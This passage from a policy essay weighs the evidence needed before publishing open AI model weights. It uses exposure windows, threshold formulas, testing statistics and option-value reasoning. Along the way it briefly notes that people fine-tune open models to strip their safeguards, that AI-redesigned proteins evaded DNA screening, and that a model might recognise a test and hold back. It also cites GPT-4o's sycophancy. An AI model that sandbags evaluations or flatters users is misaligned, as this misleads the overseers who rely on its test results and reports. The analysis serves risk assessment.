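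Altered copies on public sites are easier to count, though this misses copies that nobody uploads. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can download and test one of these copies to get a fair idea of what an ordinary user can now get from the model. But a copy's existence is not evidence of a crime, since some people remove refusals only because they find them annoying.

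Watermarks and fingerprints could help trace a model. A watermark in text is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a detector can pick up. If separate software adds it, the user can switch that software off. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes, such as fine-tuning, merging two models and compressing the weights, made current ones undetectable. A fingerprint can be an odd answer to a secret question. An investigator can identify a model offered as a public service by asking it the question, but can't query a private copy on a criminal's laptop.

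Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. This works reasonably well for a single pair, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and the methods struggle with models that have several parents or that learned from another model's answers. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing work for safety in the documentation of 16 prominent open models, though some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

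Incident reports start from a harm, such as an attack reported by a hospital, bank or police force, and the victim often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Incident reporting is also immature. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring incidents and on studying AI systems in the field.

Forensic work after an attack can provide the strongest evidence. If investigators seize the attacker's computer, they may find the weights and a history of prompts. They could then test whether that model supplied a step the attacker would otherwise have failed at. If they have only the attack code or the pathogen, they will rarely be able to tell which model helped, or whether any did. If the attacker ran the model offline and wiped the disk, no provider will have another copy of the records.

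Tse and colleagues recommend combining several of these signs and sharing warnings between companies. They expect this to reveal some types of misuse without restoring the developer's ability to observe its model.

### What people can do after a discovery

If researchers establish that a popular open model can do something dangerous, the developer can warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the file, but copies of earlier withdrawn models, such as WizardLM-2, stayed in circulation. The sites would also have to find altered versions, which may have different names, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Companies that run the model for customers are easier to reach. They can add a filter or drop the model, which would stop misusers who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves.

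The developer can also publish a corrected version, but attackers will not install it and many honest businesses will be slow to switch, so it helps most with preventing accidents, such as a customer-service program giving dangerous advice to people who did not ask for it.

The other option is to make the capability less useful to attackers. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can run it on their own programs and fix what it finds. Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly helped foil a real attempt to exploit one in 2025 (Bengio et al.). Defenders can also divide networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and keep backups offline. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, but organisations with small security teams will be slow to adopt them.

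One of the main defences in biology is screening orders for DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence may need to buy pieces of DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A person with excellent instructions from an open model could still fail at this step. The screening software may need updating as models improve. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could evade the software, and that an update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening doesn't stop someone from obtaining a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, and it is of little use if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen.

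Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related threats. They cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that outside defences will close the exposure window soon after a dangerous capability is discovered, particularly if that capability is biological.

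### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

The absence of reports of serious misuse in the months after an open release is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the developer and the public would never find out about much of the misuse.

A lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that an open model is not being misused. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is seriously misusing a model. Suppose also that such misuse would come to light within a year 60% of the time if the model is hosted, but only 10% of the time if it is open. After a year without reports, the probability of misuse falls to about 29% for the hosted model, but only to about 47% for the open one.

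*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. If such a group ran an open model on its own computers, the developer would not see how the group used it.

The lack of reports is not evidence of hidden attacks either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference may explain much of the lack of reports so far, but it is less reassuring about small open models, which are cheap and easy to adapt.

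*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, described the work to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A major event is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Casper expects that the model involved will probably be either open or closed but poorly safeguarded.

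This prediction is fairly cautious, since it mainly rules out hosted models with strong safeguards. It also treats a hosted model with weak safeguards as comparable to one with open weights, which seems right for the first attack. Afterwards, though, the provider of a hosted model could search its records, look for other customers asking similar questions, and fix the weakness in its safeguards. With an open model, investigators might take months to identify the model, and everyone who already had the weights could go on using them. Casper hopes the study will help prevent a second or third attack if the first one happens.

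Investigators might also never identify the model an attacker used, which they would need to know to test the prediction. A hosted model is much easier to identify because its provider has records, so a tally of known AI-assisted attacks would probably understate the share that involved open weights.

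## How the length of exposure changes the evidence a release needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh a fairly certain benefit against harm that will happen only if its tests missed something. For a rough calculation, let p be the probability that the model has a dangerous capability the tests missed, h the harm people would do with it each month, T the exposure window in months, and B the benefit of the release, in the same units as the harm.

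If the capability exists, it does harm of h × T in total. The expected harm of the release is therefore p × h × T, and the release is worthwhile when B is larger than that. Dividing by h × T gives the highest acceptable probability of a miss:

highest acceptable p = B / (h × T)

If the window doubles and nothing else changes, the acceptable probability halves.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

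| | Hosted model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per month if the capability exists (h) | 10 | 10 |
| Exposure window (T) | 2 months | 36 months |
| Total harm if the capability exists (h × T) | 20 | 360 |
| Benefit of release (B) | 10 | 18 |
| Highest acceptable p | 50% | 5% |

Publishing the weights brings nearly twice the benefit, but the exposure lasts 18 times as long, so the acceptable probability of missing a dangerous capability is a tenth as high.

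The 50% threshold for the hosted model depends on the provider finding and fixing the problem within two months. If the provider took 20 months, the hosted model would need to meet the same 5% threshold as the open one. Providers have caught some misuse within days or weeks, but nobody knows how long undetected misuse lasts.

If p is 5%, publishing the weights is no better than not releasing the model. But a developer can usually host the model instead, which would still bring a net benefit of 9. Publishing is better than hosting only if p is below about 2.4%, because only then does the extra benefit of 8 exceed the expected harm from 34 more months of exposure.

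The length of exposure matters even though an open model's benefits also last for years, because benefit and harm don't always end together. The provider of a hosted model can often stop the misuse and keep the model running, so two months of harm may come with three years of benefit. If the provider could stop the misuse only by withdrawing the model after two months, it would lose nearly all the benefit whenever the capability was real. The highest acceptable p for hosting would then fall from 50% to about 34%, assuming the benefit arrives evenly over 36 months.

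Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes a level set by the treatment's benefits and harms. They warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. For an AI release, p should therefore be only the probability that the capability exists, and h should account for the chance that anyone misuses it.

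The example uses the same monthly harm for both models, which probably favours open weights. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for its release mode. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. They conclude that a model may be acceptable if only trusted users have access, but unacceptable through a public API or as open weights. For a model that can carry out a whole network attack, they calculate that restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-API level to keep expected harm below $1 billion a year. Their inputs are illustrative guesses, so the 1.5% is a target for auditors to check, and nobody has shown that an existing access scheme can meet it.

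Economists have found a similar pattern in ordinary software. *Patching the Cloud* compares a vendor that runs software on its own servers with one whose customers install it themselves. In its mathematical model, the hosted vendor profits most by releasing earlier and with more defects, even though it bears more of their cost. *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a comparable maker of physical goods but invests more in fixing it afterwards. In both models, the vendor maximizes its own profit. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack are not the developer's customers, so a developer that considers only its own costs may accept too high a p, even for a hosted model.

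### What a test has to catch

A developer cannot observe p directly, so it has to start with an estimate and revise it after testing. To continue the invented example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models like this one have the dangerous capability, so p starts at 20%. A test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It misses 80 of the 200 dangerous models and clears 720 of the 800 harmless ones. Of the 800 models with a clean result, 80 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers p to 10%, which is low enough for hosting but not for open weights.

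Hosting would have met its 50% limit even without the test. The test is still useful because 120 of the 200 models it flags are dangerous, so a flagged model has a p of 60%, which is too high even for hosting.

With the same rate of false alarms, the test must catch about 81% of real capabilities to bring p down to 5%. It must catch about 91% to bring p down to 2.4%, the point at which publishing becomes better than hosting.

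A developer could also repeat the 60% test. If errors in the two rounds were independent, only 32 dangerous models would pass both, along with 648 harmless ones, and p would be 4.7%. The second round would wrongly flag another 72 harmless models. But two rounds with the same token budget could easily miss the same capability for the same reason.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, decides how strong a clean result must be by comparing the loss from releasing an unsafe model with the loss from a needless delay. In the paper's invented example, the net loss from wrongly releasing the hosted model equals the benefit lost by wrongly withholding it. For the open model, the loss from a wrong release is 19 times as large.

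Kaur also calculates how many test prompts a developer would need. Suppose the developer considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds. To distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 from one that does so half as often, it would need 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If the suspected rate were one in 10,000, it would need about 92,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A fixed list of questions can therefore give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

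Skilled testers can do much better with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team's full campaign of attacks finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign found nothing, p would fall from 20% to about 2.7%, low enough to publish the weights in the invented example. A high success rate is not enough to show that a test is good, because a team that reported harm in 90% of both kinds of model would learn nothing from a campaign that found no harm.

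Testers can measure how often their test detects a dangerous capability by running it on a model known to have that capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a high catch rate may overstate how well the test works, because the model under test might recognise the test and hold back when the known dangerous model did not. A developer that relies on an 81% catch rate to justify publishing weights should at least be able to show how it arrived at that figure.

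More sensitive tests may do more to prevent outright misses than to speed up detection. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of testing as AI improves. In it, changing the tests' sensitivity typically had a much larger effect on the chance of never noticing that AI models had become too dangerous than on the delay in noticing it.

### When the harm is a single catastrophe

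The simple formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily, as it might with fraud, but most of the damage from an engineered epidemic could come from one event. If such catastrophes occur at an average rate of r per month while the capability remains open to misuse, the probability of at least one within T months is 1 − e^(−rT). This probability grows almost in proportion to T at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

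| Rate of catastrophe (r) | Within 2 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per month | 10% | 83% |
| 1 per month | 86% | Nearly 100% |

At the slower rate, the average wait is 20 months, so a provider that needs two months to fix a hosted model will usually do so in time. At the faster rate, the catastrophe will probably happen before the fix, so hosting gives little protection. To keep the probability of catastrophe to 10%, the provider would have to find and fix the problem in about three days. Even GPT-4o's obvious sycophancy took OpenAI about five days to correct.

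A fast catastrophe can reverse the order of the two limits. Suppose the catastrophe would do 200 units of harm and the benefits are still 10 and 18. At the slower rate, the highest acceptable p is about 53% for hosting and 11% for open weights. At the faster rate, it is about 6% for hosting and 9% for open weights. Hosting's shorter window now makes little difference, so the open model's limit is slightly higher because its benefit is larger. This calculation leaves out the protection from a hosted model's filters and the value of withdrawing the model before a second attack.

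Experts' forecasts for biology imply a much slower rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team on the test by April 2025, years earlier than most of the experts expected.

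The increase is about 0.1 percentage points a month. If one missed capability caused all of it, the added risk would be about 0.2% over two months and 3.5% over 36. At rates this low, the risk is almost proportional to time, so the length of the window matters nearly as much as in the simple formula. The fast case seems more plausible for cyber attacks, which need no laboratory.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the result would be 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. In the formula, that is roughly $17 billion of harm over two months and $300 billion over 36. For a release worth $3 billion, p could then be as high as about 18% if the model were hosted, but only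 1% if the weights were open. The forecast is about AI in general, so assigning all of the harm to one model overstates that model's effect if attackers have substitutes.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

For a new kind of model, a developer may have no good basis for the starting figure of 20%. The developer can still sometimes decide, because it only needs to know whether p is above or below the limit. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people can agree on a range but not on the probabilities within it.

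If experts agree only that p is between 8% and 30%, the developer in the invented example can host the model but should not publish its weights. If the range is 2% to 20%, hosting is still acceptable, but the case for publishing is unresolved. Publishing weights therefore requires an estimate that is more precise as well as lower. That precision is also harder to achieve. Tse and colleagues point out that the remaining risk of an open model is more uncertain than that of a hosted one because it depends on whether safety training survives other people's changes.

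Some people would ignore probabilities altogether and choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. A related rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and minimises the largest shortfall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes both as ways to make precaution exact. This is how they apply to the invented example:

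| Choice | Net benefit if the capability is absent | Net benefit if it is present | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 18 | −342 | 342 |
| Host the model | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Do not release it | 0 | 0 | 18 |

A developer following maximin would not release the model, because not releasing has the best worst-case result, 0. One following minimax regret would host it. Neither would publish the weights, and a better test would not change either decision unless it ruled out the capability completely. This is a serious drawback in a rule for deciding how much evidence a release needs.

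The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limits maximin to cases where reliable probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people care little about the gains they would give up. A model that might help with a pathogen could meet the first three conditions. The last is harder to meet, and *‘We simply do not know’* warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. But hosting a model instead of publishing its weights preserves some of those gains, so worst-case reasoning is a more persuasive argument for choosing hosting over open weights than for releasing nothing.

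*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is that people cannot assign exact probabilities and so should assume unfavourable ones. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Better tests can address the first concern but not the second.

A reasonable compromise is to use the highest credible value of p. If the range is 2% to 20%, the developer would treat p as 20% and keep the weights private until further testing brought the top of the range below 5%. This is cautious, but it still lets evidence change the decision. The range has to be credible because someone can always imagine a higher number.

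Testers should not exaggerate p because a mistake would be serious, since h already accounts for that in the formula. Philosophers of science disagree about a related question, whether scientists should demand more evidence when an error would be more harmful. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they must. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject that view and list earlier replies, including Isaac Levi's distinction between accepting a claim as true and acting on it. Releasing a model is an action, so the two sides need not disagree here. Testers can report their best estimate of p, and whoever decides on the release can apply the limit.

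### A stricter requirement without a ban

Developers can still publish open weights if stronger evidence is required. In the invented example, the developer can publish once p is low enough. For a low-risk product such as a recipe sorter, h might be 0.1. Even if the flaw certainly existed, the total harm over 36 months would then be 3.6, well below the benefit of 18, so the developer would not need to test for it.

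Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. An open model enters a more dangerous zone at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. OpenAI applied a similar idea to its own open models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases because it would have no meaningful remedies after release.

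A strict requirement can still amount to a ban if no affordable test can meet it. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds of danger if the suspected failure were rarer than about one prompt in 70,000. In such cases, Kaur advises relying on other evidence instead of asking for larger prompt sets. This might include attacks by skilled teams, or proof that the developer kept the hazardous material out of the training data.

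*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for release decisions based on concrete criteria that developers can test. For open weights, a regulator could state the highest p it will accept, the catch rate a test must achieve on a model known to be dangerous, and the other evidence it will consider when tests are inconclusive. Without such criteria, a developer could keep testing indefinitely and never learn whether it had done enough.

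## Option value and the case for waiting

The calculations so far treat a release as a single decision, made with whatever evidence the developer has at the time. But a developer can also host the model first and decide later whether to publish the weights, a step it cannot reverse.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. For a developer, it is how much better hosting now and deciding later is than the best final decision available today. Option value can justify a delay even when p, the probability of a missed capability, is low enough to make publication worthwhile.

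### Wildernesses, investments and regulation

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value to people is unknown. Society can still develop the land later if it preserves it now, but it cannot restore the wilderness after development. Preservation is therefore worth more to a planner who expects to learn more about that value than to one who ignores that possibility.

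Arrow and Fisher called this extra worth quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about the average result. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

*Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich, 2000) illustrates the value of waiting with an investment. A project costs 500 and earns 200 in the first period. In the second, it earns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, investing immediately is worth about 155 on average. An investor who waits loses the first 200 but learns the second-period outcome before deciding, and pays the 500 only if the project will earn 1,000. Waiting is worth about 227 on average, so the option to wait is worth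 about 73.

The option to wait has value only if the investment is irreversible and new information is coming. If the investor could recover the 500, investing at once and pulling out after bad news would be better. If no information were coming, waiting would only lose the first period's income.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory for business decisions in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company can use it, for example, to decide at what copper price to open a new mine. The usual lesson, as Tewari explains in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), is that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it cannot undo.

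In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns this reasoning into advice for regulators, called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein later described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. For an AI model that is still private, the premium is whatever people lose by not having the weights yet. The principle does not set the size of a reasonable premium, which depends on what the delay is likely to reveal.

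### What a six-month delay is worth

The open model in the earlier invented example brings a benefit of 18, spread evenly over 36 months, and causes a loss of 360 if the tests missed a dangerous capability. Suppose the probability p that they missed one is 4%. Publishing now is then worth 18 − 14.4 = 3.6, which is better than not releasing the model.

The developer could instead host the model for six months and then publish the weights, unless hosted use has revealed the capability. The delay reduces the benefit from 18 to 15. The value of waiting depends on how likely hosted use is to reveal the capability if it exists.

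| Chance of revealing the capability | Chance that the developer publishes | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 98% | 14.7 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 15 | 14.4 | 0.6 |

If q is the chance of revealing the capability, waiting is worth 0.6 + 13.8q. Publishing now is worth 3.6, so waiting is better only if q is above about 22%.

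This calculation leaves out the benefit and harm of the hosted period. With the earlier figures for the hosted model, six months of hosting would produce a benefit of roughly 1.7. The expected harm would be 0.8 if the provider stopped the misuse after two months, or 2.4 if it never noticed. Including these amounts could change a close decision in either direction.

The example also assumes that misuse lasts 36 months regardless of the publication date. If outside defences would make the capability harmless on a fixed date, publishing six months later would also shorten the misuse by six months. The loss would fall to 300, and waiting would be worthwhile even if it had only about a 5% chance of revealing the capability.

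Whether to wait also depends on the starting value of p. If p is below about 0.9%, six months is too long to wait even if hosted use would certainly reveal the capability, because the model is so unlikely to have it. If p is 10%, publishing now would lose 18 on average, so a developer who had to decide today would keep the weights private. But if hosted use had an 80% chance of revealing the capability, hosting the model for six months and publishing only if the capability didn't appear would be worth 6.6, so the option to wait makes an open release possible.

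Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose that each six months of hosting has a 50% chance of revealing a capability that is still hidden, and that p starts at 4%.

| Months of hosting before publication | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 8.0 |
| 18 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 4.9 |

Waiting a second six months adds little, and waiting a third makes things worse. If no dangerous capability has been found by then, most likely there isn't one, and every further month of waiting still loses 0.5 of the benefit.

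### What the developer has to learn and be free to do

Waiting has option value only if the developer learns something about the capability in question. Ordinary users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but they would be unlikely to notice that a model could help grow a virus. If a provider's own filter blocks every dangerous biology question, it protects the public but also leaves the developer with no evidence of how the model would have replied.

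A developer is more likely to find a dangerous capability during the hosted period if it searches actively. It can repeat its tests with larger token budgets, run them without the filters, and let outside specialists fine-tune the model on its servers. Some of this work doesn't require a public hosted release. When the developer estimates the value of waiting, it should therefore count only what the extra months are likely to reveal, not what an inexpensive test could have found before anyone used the model.

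Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, analyses a similar choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy a system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. In Tewari's mathematical model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and a pilot more valuable but doesn't change the value of immediate deployment. Even when uncertainty is high, a pilot beats waiting only if the company expects to gain more from what it learns than the pilot costs.

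A hosted release resembles a pilot because it lets a developer learn without full commitment. Unlike Tewari's pilot, which brings no operating income, a hosted model can earn money and be useful from the start. It is also riskier for outsiders. The most a company can lose on Tewari's pilot is its cost, but someone could misuse a hosted model to cause an epidemic, or steal the weights and end the developer's option to keep them private.

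The developer must also be free to act on what it learns. Tewari cites earlier management research holding that a series of decisions is a real option only if a meaningful choice remains at the end. If a developer has promised investors that it will publish in June, and will do so whatever it finds, waiting is worth 0.6 in the example even if hosted use is certain to reveal the capability. That is worse than publishing now, because the developer would not act on the information it gained by waiting.

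The opposite failure is a delay that was meant to be temporary but never ends. Option value can't justify keeping weights private permanently, because an option to publish has no value to a developer that will never use it, though the developer may have other good reasons. Developers can make both failures less likely by setting a date for the next decision and saying in advance what findings would prevent publication.

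### Whether expecting to learn justifies precaution

People often argue against precaution on the grounds that better information is coming. If scientists will soon know whether a substance is harmful, giving it up today may seem wasteful. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, call this strategy of waiting to learn before acting "learn then act" and compare it with "act then learn".

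In one model, people consume a good in two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes in the second period and depends on the amount consumed in both. Between the periods, researchers learn more about the toxicity. Expecting this news has two opposing effects on how much people should consume at first. They can consume more, because they will be able to adjust once they know the danger. But they will also take larger risks if the news is reassuring, which makes their future more uncertain, and cautious people prepare for an uncertain future by consuming less now.

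Better information leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion reflects how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence reflects how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. For a utility function v, which measures the satisfaction people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″.

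For one standard family of utility functions, this condition requires a relative risk aversion below 1. Someone at exactly 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth, so the people in the model would have to accept that bet. Gollier and colleagues describe such conditions as restrictive but plausible. Adding an explicit limit on undoing the first decision changes the result little.

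The result weakens the general claim that more scientific uncertainty always calls for more caution. It is less of a problem for a decision about one model's weights, because a developer either publishes them or does not, and the original irreversibility effect holds for all-or-nothing choices. People in the toxicity model can instead consume a little more or less. The toxicity model would better fit an industry that publishes slightly more capable weights every few months, if the danger builds up gradually.

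*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and does so whenever information is worth more to people with more flexibility. A single release seems to meet that condition, because a developer can do far more about a dangerous capability while it still has the only copy of the model.

Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, identify three effects that may support early precaution: irreversibility, the tendency to prepare for a riskier future, and a dislike of unknown probabilities. But in a book chapter on the principle, Gollier and Treich conclude that preserving more flexibility whenever uncertainty grows has "a weak economic basis", because other effects intervene. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to justify protectionism. A company that sells access to a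 hosted model would gain if regulators made its rivals keep their weights private, so when it calls for more time, regulators should ask what it expects anyone to learn in that time.

### Precaution has irreversible costs

Precautions can also be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a policy against pollution may require power stations to install expensive equipment, and that money cannot be recovered if the pollution later proves harmless. This is a reason to delay the policy. But the damage from pollution may also be permanent, which is a reason to adopt the policy early, so irreversibility can favor either waiting or acting early overall.

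*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion, all of it unrecoverable, and prevents expected damage of $2.5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support adopting it immediately. But in ten years society will know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and at $10 the policy is not worth its cost. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, for a net gain of $87 million.

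The answer changes if the pollution lasts longer, with 1% of it disappearing each year instead of 2%. The extra damage from waiting then rises to $1.492 billion, and society should act now. Permanent damage favours early precaution here, as Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would suggest.

Greater uncertainty has the opposite effect in this example. If the two possible damages are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the average is the same, but waiting then comes out ahead by $506 million. The worse outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because in that case society adopts the policy either now or in ten years. The comparison depends on how much society would regret the expense if the pollution turned out to be harmless.

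Pindyck's earlier paper shows the same effect when information arrives continuously. Society should wait until the damage per ton reaches the ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no expected trend in the damage, and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage must be twice the ordinary threshold before the policy is worthwhile. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* corrects another part of the paper, in which costs rise with the square of pollution, but confirms the simpler version used here.

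The later paper *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* also finds that the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic kind, which comes from sunk costs and inflexible policy, is often the larger.

However, delaying precautions has sometimes been harmful. Treich describes how scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer until 1987. Waiting for more evidence meant continuing to release ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1974 a catastrophe seemed unlikely, and reducing emissions would surely have cost far more than the expected benefit. Treich objects that this reasoning leaves out how hard the damage is to reverse and how knowledge improves.

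Withholding an AI model's weights for six months is easier to reverse than installing pollution equipment. The developer can end the delay at any time and lose only the benefits the model would have provided in the meantime, so Pindyck's argument against early precaution is weaker here. It would apply more strongly to a licensing system for open models if the system were costly and a government could not easily dismantle it.

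Even a short delay can permanently reduce the benefit of publication if businesses tire of waiting, build their products on another model and never return. In the example with a 50% chance of revealing the capability, waiting is ahead by 3.9, so a further permanent loss of about 4 would cancel its advantage. A developer that expects such a loss should look for a quicker way to learn whether the model has the capability, such as more intensive testing before release.

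### A company's option and society's interest

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the theory to AI releases. In its mathematical model, a company privately observes the state of its product, which changes randomly over time. The company can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a small round of fine-tuning, or a costly "pivot", such as moving to a new base model. It does best by leaving the product alone until the state reaches either a lower threshold, where it patches, or an upper one, where it pivots.

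The company also decides how often to publish results on performance and safety. Buhai predicts that it will publish less just before a major change and then release a burst of information. The paper proposes ways to test this against companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

Buhai's model helps explain why companies alternate between long quiet periods, small updates and major launches. It does not compare hosted AI models with open-weight ones. Its measure of irreversibility includes the cost to a new owner of changing the product after a takeover, which is a different problem from recalling other people's copies of released weights.

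The model also assumes that the company chooses its releases to maximize its own value, not society's. Buhai's policy analysis defines "welfare" as the company's value plus the gains to its buyers. This leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a patient at a hospital that someone attacks using the AI model.

Leaving out those victims can reverse the decision to wait. Suppose a company receives the whole benefit of 18 from publishing its weights but bears only 36, a tenth of the loss from a missed capability. With p at 4%, publishing now is worth about 16.6 to the company. Waiting six months is worth about 14.0 if hosted use has a 50% chance of revealing the capability, and 14.4 if hosted use is certain to reveal it. The company would therefore publish immediately, although waiting is worth more than twice as much to society as publishing now in the first case and four times as much in the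 second.

A company can also wait too long to release a model's weights. Most of the benefit of release may go to other people, while the company earns revenue from each month of exclusive hosting. In that case, the company's own option value is a poor guide to how long the public should wait.

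## Whether withholding weights delays harmful use

Withholding a model's weights protects people only from attackers who cannot get the same help elsewhere. If another developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, the delay prevents about six months of harm. Critics of strict rules for open weights can accept that nobody can recall a published model and still argue that most of the later misuse would have happened anyway with another model. If they are right, a much longer exposure window may add little harm, and the argument's fourth premise is much weaker than it looks.

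### Marginal risk

A substitute is another model or tool that gives someone much the same capability. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk from existing substitutes.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a six-step method for assessing open models. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, works out how common the misuse is without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states any remaining uncertainties.

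Estimates of marginal risk can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce than Photoshop did, many of the models ran on a laptop, and people had already used them to hurt others. The judgement about software flaws is nearly three years old and predates models that can attack a whole simulated network on their own.

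Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies therefore established neither that open models add risk nor that they are safe.

The method covers only known kinds of risk and does not weigh risks against benefits, so Kapoor and colleagues do not offer it as a complete rule for release decisions. It is also hard to apply to a missed capability, because a developer can't look for substitutes for a skill it doesn't know its model has. The developer can still compare the models indirectly, by running a wide range of tests on the new model and an existing open one. If they perform similarly, the new model is less likely to have a dangerous skill that the older one lacks.

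*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

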